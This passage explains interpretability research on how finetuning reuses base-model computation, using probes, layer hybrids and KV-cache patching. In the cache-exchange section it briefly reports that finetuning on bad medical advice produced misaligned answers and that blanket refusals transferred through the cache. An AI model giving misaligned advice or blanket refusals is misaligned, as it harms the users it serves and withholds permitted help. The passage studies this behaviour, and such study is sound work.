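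In 7 of the 14 declines, the base model already ordered the texts the wrong way round and finetuning made the wrong order more pronounced, so "less sensitive" is a slightly misleading description. For example, Qwen3-8B's $d'$ went from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Its answers came to depend more on whatever separates the two kinds of text, but in the wrong direction. Gemma 3 12B, however, lost a real ability on the textbook summaries, where its $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

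It is also doubtful that the models represent AI authorship independently of genre. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, it tended to score human text as more AI-like than AI text in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The same features can indicate AI authorship in one genre and human authorship in another. Each probe was trained with labels from its own genre, but the model was asked to judge the texts without labels showing which way to interpret those features. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved most of the answers, though the finetuned models still did worse than their base models.

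This half of the study is hard to check because the texts are confidential, are under copyright or lack their writers' consent to publication. The code and the statements for the negation test are public. The study is a preprint by a single author.

### Judging negated statements

In the other test, the models read statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and answered "True" or "False". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, giving a $d'$ of 4.54, the highest that 748 pairs allow. The table compares the answers, with the change in authorship averaged over the three sets of texts.

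| Model | Authorship, mean change in $d'$ | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Four base models did much worse than their probes, and finetuning closed most or all of the gap. The two Gemma base models assigned only 18–32% of their probability to the words "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, the improvement was already present after imitation finetuning.

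Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined the fact with the negation and merely failed to use the result, but the perfect probes don't show this. Let $m$ be 1 if the city is in the country named and 0 if it isn't, and let $n$ be 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. A statement is true when exactly one of the two is 1. No weighted sum of $m$ and $n$ could separate true statements from false ones if the probe had to judge plain and negated statements together. But Laubrock fitted these probes to negated statements alone, where $n$ is always 1 and a statement is true whenever $m$ is 0, so the probe only has to give $m$ a negative weight. It could therefore score perfectly on a base model that represents where Bokaro is but ignores the "not".

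Another of Laubrock's results suggests that OLMo 2 and Apertus were in roughly this position. A probe fitted to plain statements in the base model ordered the negated ones the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. This would happen if the probe tracked only whether the city and the country belong together. After imitation finetuning, a probe fitted in the same way gave 0.69 and 3.05. Finetuning may therefore have taught these models to combine two properties that they already represented, which is more than learning to read out an existing judgment. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models answered perfectly, so a model can learn the combination before finetuning. Fitting one probe to plain and negated statements together would show which of the other base models had done so.

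### Where the changes lie

Laubrock tested which layers matter by building hybrids with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, a hybrid's behaviour depended more on its lower layers, which suggests that finetuning changed more than the last steps before the answer. The Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43, and the model after imitation finetuning had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the finetuned model had a $d'$ of 0.59, and the reverse hybrid had −0.50.

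Both hybrids fall outside the range of the two models they came from, so joining the layers itself affects the results. Hybrids stayed close to that range on a task that finetuning had barely affected. But the models did well on that task, and a judgment near chance is probably easier to disrupt. For negated statements, the repair depended mostly on layers 9 to 16.

Laubrock also patched activations from one checkpoint into the other at specific prompt positions. At layer 16, replacing the activations over the text to be judged made no difference to the authorship judgement, but replacing those over the question and answer cue that followed transferred the whole change. This suggests that finetuning changed how the model uses the text to answer the question, without changing how it represents the text.

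By layer 16, however, the later positions have already drawn on the text many times, so replacing its activations there may be too late to matter. When the test was repeated at 12 different layers, the activations over the text did not carry the authorship change at any of them in OLMo 2. In Apertus, they carried roughly a quarter to a half of it in the lower layers.

For negated statements in OLMo 2, patching the finetuned model's activations on the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's later layers turned these activations into correct answers, so the readout was already adequate and finetuning had changed the activations it received. The result was similar (75%) when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on the model having already seen the question. In the other three models tested, the largest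 share of the repair transferred was between 19% and 45%.

The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that finetuning should change only how a model responds to a text, not how it represents the text. In OLMo 2, the authorship results roughly fit this expectation, but the results on negated statements do not, even though both come from the same finetuning.

### What 2,000 labelled examples did

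To find out why finetuning helped with one judgment and harmed the other, Laubrock searched the data used for OLMo 2's imitation finetuning. It contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge who wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another.

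| Test texts | $d'$ with correct labels | $d'$ with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news articles from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Finetuning on a few correct labels was enough to make the answers use information that was already available. It also made the answers worse on the chats, where the signs of AI writing are different. At the text positions, probes transferred between the base and finetuned models with almost no loss, so finetuning seems to have hardly changed how the texts are represented.

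The failure on the chats provides the best evidence of reuse. Laubrock fitted a probe for AI-written news in the base model and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word or character counts explained little of the answers beyond what the probe explained. A model that had learned to recognise AI authorship from scratch, using the news articles, would have had no particular reason to match the base model's probe so closely. The training therefore seems to have connected the answer to a direction that the base model already had, and the model kept following that direction even where it gave wrong answers.

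This experiment doesn't explain why the released OLMo 2 model got worse. Finetuning the base model on the 20,000 conversations without any authorship judgments left its answers roughly unchanged, whereas the full finetuning, on some 940,000 conversations, had made them worse. A search for certain phrases can also miss relevant training examples.

### Early layers from one model, late layers from the other

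Hybrids can also show whether a change in the late layers works by itself or needs changes in the earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its finetuned successor, splitting the network about 60% of the way through.

For each prompt, both models continue the text until they first disagree about the next token. Call the finetuned model's choice $t^{+}$ and the base model's choice $t^{-}$. With early layers $U$ from one model and late layers $L$ from either, the margin is

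$$Y(U, L) = \mathrm{logit}(t^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(t^{-})$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so the margin is the log of the odds between the two tokens. The effect of swapping in the finetuned late layers is then measured twice, once on top of the base model's early layers and once on top of the finetuned model's:

$$\Delta_{base} = Y(U_{base}, L_{ft}) - Y(U_{base}, L_{base})$$

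$$\Delta_{ft} = Y(U_{ft}, L_{ft}) - Y(U_{ft}, L_{base})$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_{ft} - \Delta_{base}$. It is near zero if the late layers have the same effect with either set of early layers, and positive if the late layers work better with the early layers they were trained with.

Zhou applied this to five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the finetuned late layers added 0.759 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.439 after the finetuned ones, so

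$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$$

With base early layers, swapping in the finetuned late layers roughly doubled the odds of the finetuned model's token over the base model's token. With finetuned early layers, the same swap multiplied those odds by about eleven. The effect was larger with finetuned early layers in all five pairs and at every boundary between early and late layers that Zhou tried. The swap made the finetuned model's token the top choice in 22.3% of cases with base early layers and 51.3% with finetuned ones.

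OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B finetuned on mathematics, behaves differently. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.275 after its own, so $C$ is about −0.15, not clearly different from zero. This late change is larger than the average for the chat models, yet it works about as well on the base model's activations as on OpenMath2's own.

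So finetuned versions of the same base model can differ greatly. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, $C$ ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tulu-3 model. It rose during Tulu-3's training, from 0.46 after imitation finetuning to 1.73 after preference optimisation. But each checkpoint first diverges from the base model at different tokens, so $C$ is not measured on the same decisions at each stage.

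### What the interaction says about reuse

The toy model gives a way to interpret these numbers. Suppose that the early layers set the activity $a$ and the late layers set the weight $w$, and let the margin be $wa - 2$. The interaction is then exactly

$$C = (a_{ft} - a_{base})(w_{ft} - w_{base})$$

The table applies this to the four kinds of change described earlier, and to a case where finetuning strengthens both an existing feature's activity and its readout.

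| What finetuning did | $a$, base → finetuned | $w$, base → finetuned | $\Delta_{base}$ | $\Delta_{ft}$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New effect | 3 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| New trigger | 0 → 3 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger circuit | 3 → 3 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| New direction | 0 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Old feature, both strengthened | 1 → 3 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

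OpenMath2 has a large late effect and a near-zero interaction, similar to the "new effect" and "stronger circuit" rows. Its late layers seem to use signals that the base model's early layers already compute, so it is a good candidate for reuse of existing mechanisms.

A positive interaction is harder to interpret, because it can come from either a new direction or an old feature that finetuning strengthened in both the early and late layers. In the chat models, the finetuned late layers had about a third of their effect (0.759 of 2.439) when run on the base model's activations. They would have had no effect there if they relied only on new directions, so at least some of the late change uses what the base model already provides. But this reasoning simplifies the network to a single product of two numbers, and a mixture of new and old directions would give the same average.

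The formula is also symmetrical, so measuring how much the early layers' effect depends on the late layers gives the same $C$. This value shows that the two changes work together, but not that the early one enables the late one.

Researchers who find that a behaviour depends on a chat model's late layers have usually measured only something like $\Delta_{ft}$. This value is similar for OpenMath2 and the chat models, even though the late change depends heavily on earlier changes in the chat models and only slightly in OpenMath2. Prakash and colleagues patched attention heads from a finetuned model into its base model to check whether the base model could use the improved signals, but they did not test whether the later heads' own changes would have worked without improvements earlier in the model.

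### Familiar words and invented codes

The released models differ in data and training methods, among other things, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. The experiment finetuned the base models of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and with the answer spelled backwards. In one version, the prompts named the format in ordinary words, and in the other they used an invented code, such as "DAX", that always stood for the same format. The problems, correct responses and training settings were identical. Zhou trained each version three times on each model.

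Both versions followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but they depended differently on their early layers:

| Base model | Run | $C$, familiar words | $C$, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
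| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already makes the base model's early layers represent the requested format, so finetuned late layers can use it directly. An invented code has no meaning until the model learns one in training, and that learning evidently happened partly in the early layers. The late layers could have learned all four codes by themselves, because the base model's early layers pass on which code the prompt contained.

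The direction of the difference is consistent across six runs, but its size varies a lot. In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction stays negative even with invented codes. A negative value means the late change adds less when the early change is already present, which can happen if either change is nearly enough by itself. Zhou also changed the token used for comparison after the first analysis, because the two versions had ended up with different tokens. When only the correct token's score is used, the average difference for Qwen falls from 5.56 to 2.15, with an interval that only just excludes zero, while the Llama result hardly changes.

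Two finetuned models can therefore give the same responses while one relies more on what the base model already computes and the other relies more on what its early layers learned during finetuning. In the familiar-words version, finding a shared "JSON" feature would be a good start to explaining the response. In the "DAX" version, the same feature might exist, but the link from "DAX" to it would be new.

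### Exchanging stored states

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, divided the computation by token position instead of by layer. As a model reads a prompt, its attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for each token. In a standard transformer, later tokens can get information from earlier ones only through this store, called the KV cache. If one model reads the prompt and another writes the answer from the first model's cache, the result shows whether a behaviour depends on how the model processed the prompt or on what it does while writing.

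The researchers took three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and further finetuned each, narrowly, on 12 tasks. These chat models are their "base" models, so the results concern how finetuning reuses what a chat model already has, whether that came from pretraining or later training.

Habits learned in finetuning mostly transferred with the cache. The original chat model answered only in German when it wrote from the cache of a model finetuned to do so, and the finetuned model mostly lost the habit when it wrote from the original model's cache. Blanket refusals and misalignment behaved similarly. After finetuning on bad medical advice, one Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model did so 4.8% of the time with the finetuned model's cache, compared with 0% with its own. The cache alone did not transfer skills such as turning a sentence into a formal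 parse, which mostly stayed with the finetuned weights.

For the habits, finetuning seems to have given an existing behaviour a new trigger. The original model can already write German, and the altered cache makes it do so without being asked. Most of the effect came from a few tokens, especially in the system prompt and chat template, where Minder and colleagues also found much of the difference between base and chat models. Laubrock's prompts had no template, but the change still appeared mostly after the text, around the question and the answer cue. The important positions may be those where the prompt specifies the task.

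The failure to transfer skills is weaker evidence that finetuning built new mechanisms. Loos and Eberle cite work in which specially trained caches gave an unchanged model reasoning skills close to those of a finetuned one. An ordinary finetuned model may not put its skill into the cache, because nothing in its training requires it to. The habits were also easy cases, since a plain instruction could produce every habit the researchers classed as a response convention, such as writing in German or in lower case.

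Where the change ends up also depends on the learning rate. With a low rate, the habit of answering in German disappeared when the finetuned Qwen2.5 model wrote from the original model's cache. With a rate ten times as high, the habit survived in 64% of answers, and with a rate twenty times as high, in 86%. At all these rates, the finetuned model's cache could still make the original model answer in German. Stronger training had therefore added a second route to the same behaviour, through the weights used while writing, without removing the first. An experimenter who tested only one route could mistake the habit for just a new trigger for an old ability, or just a change in how the model writes.
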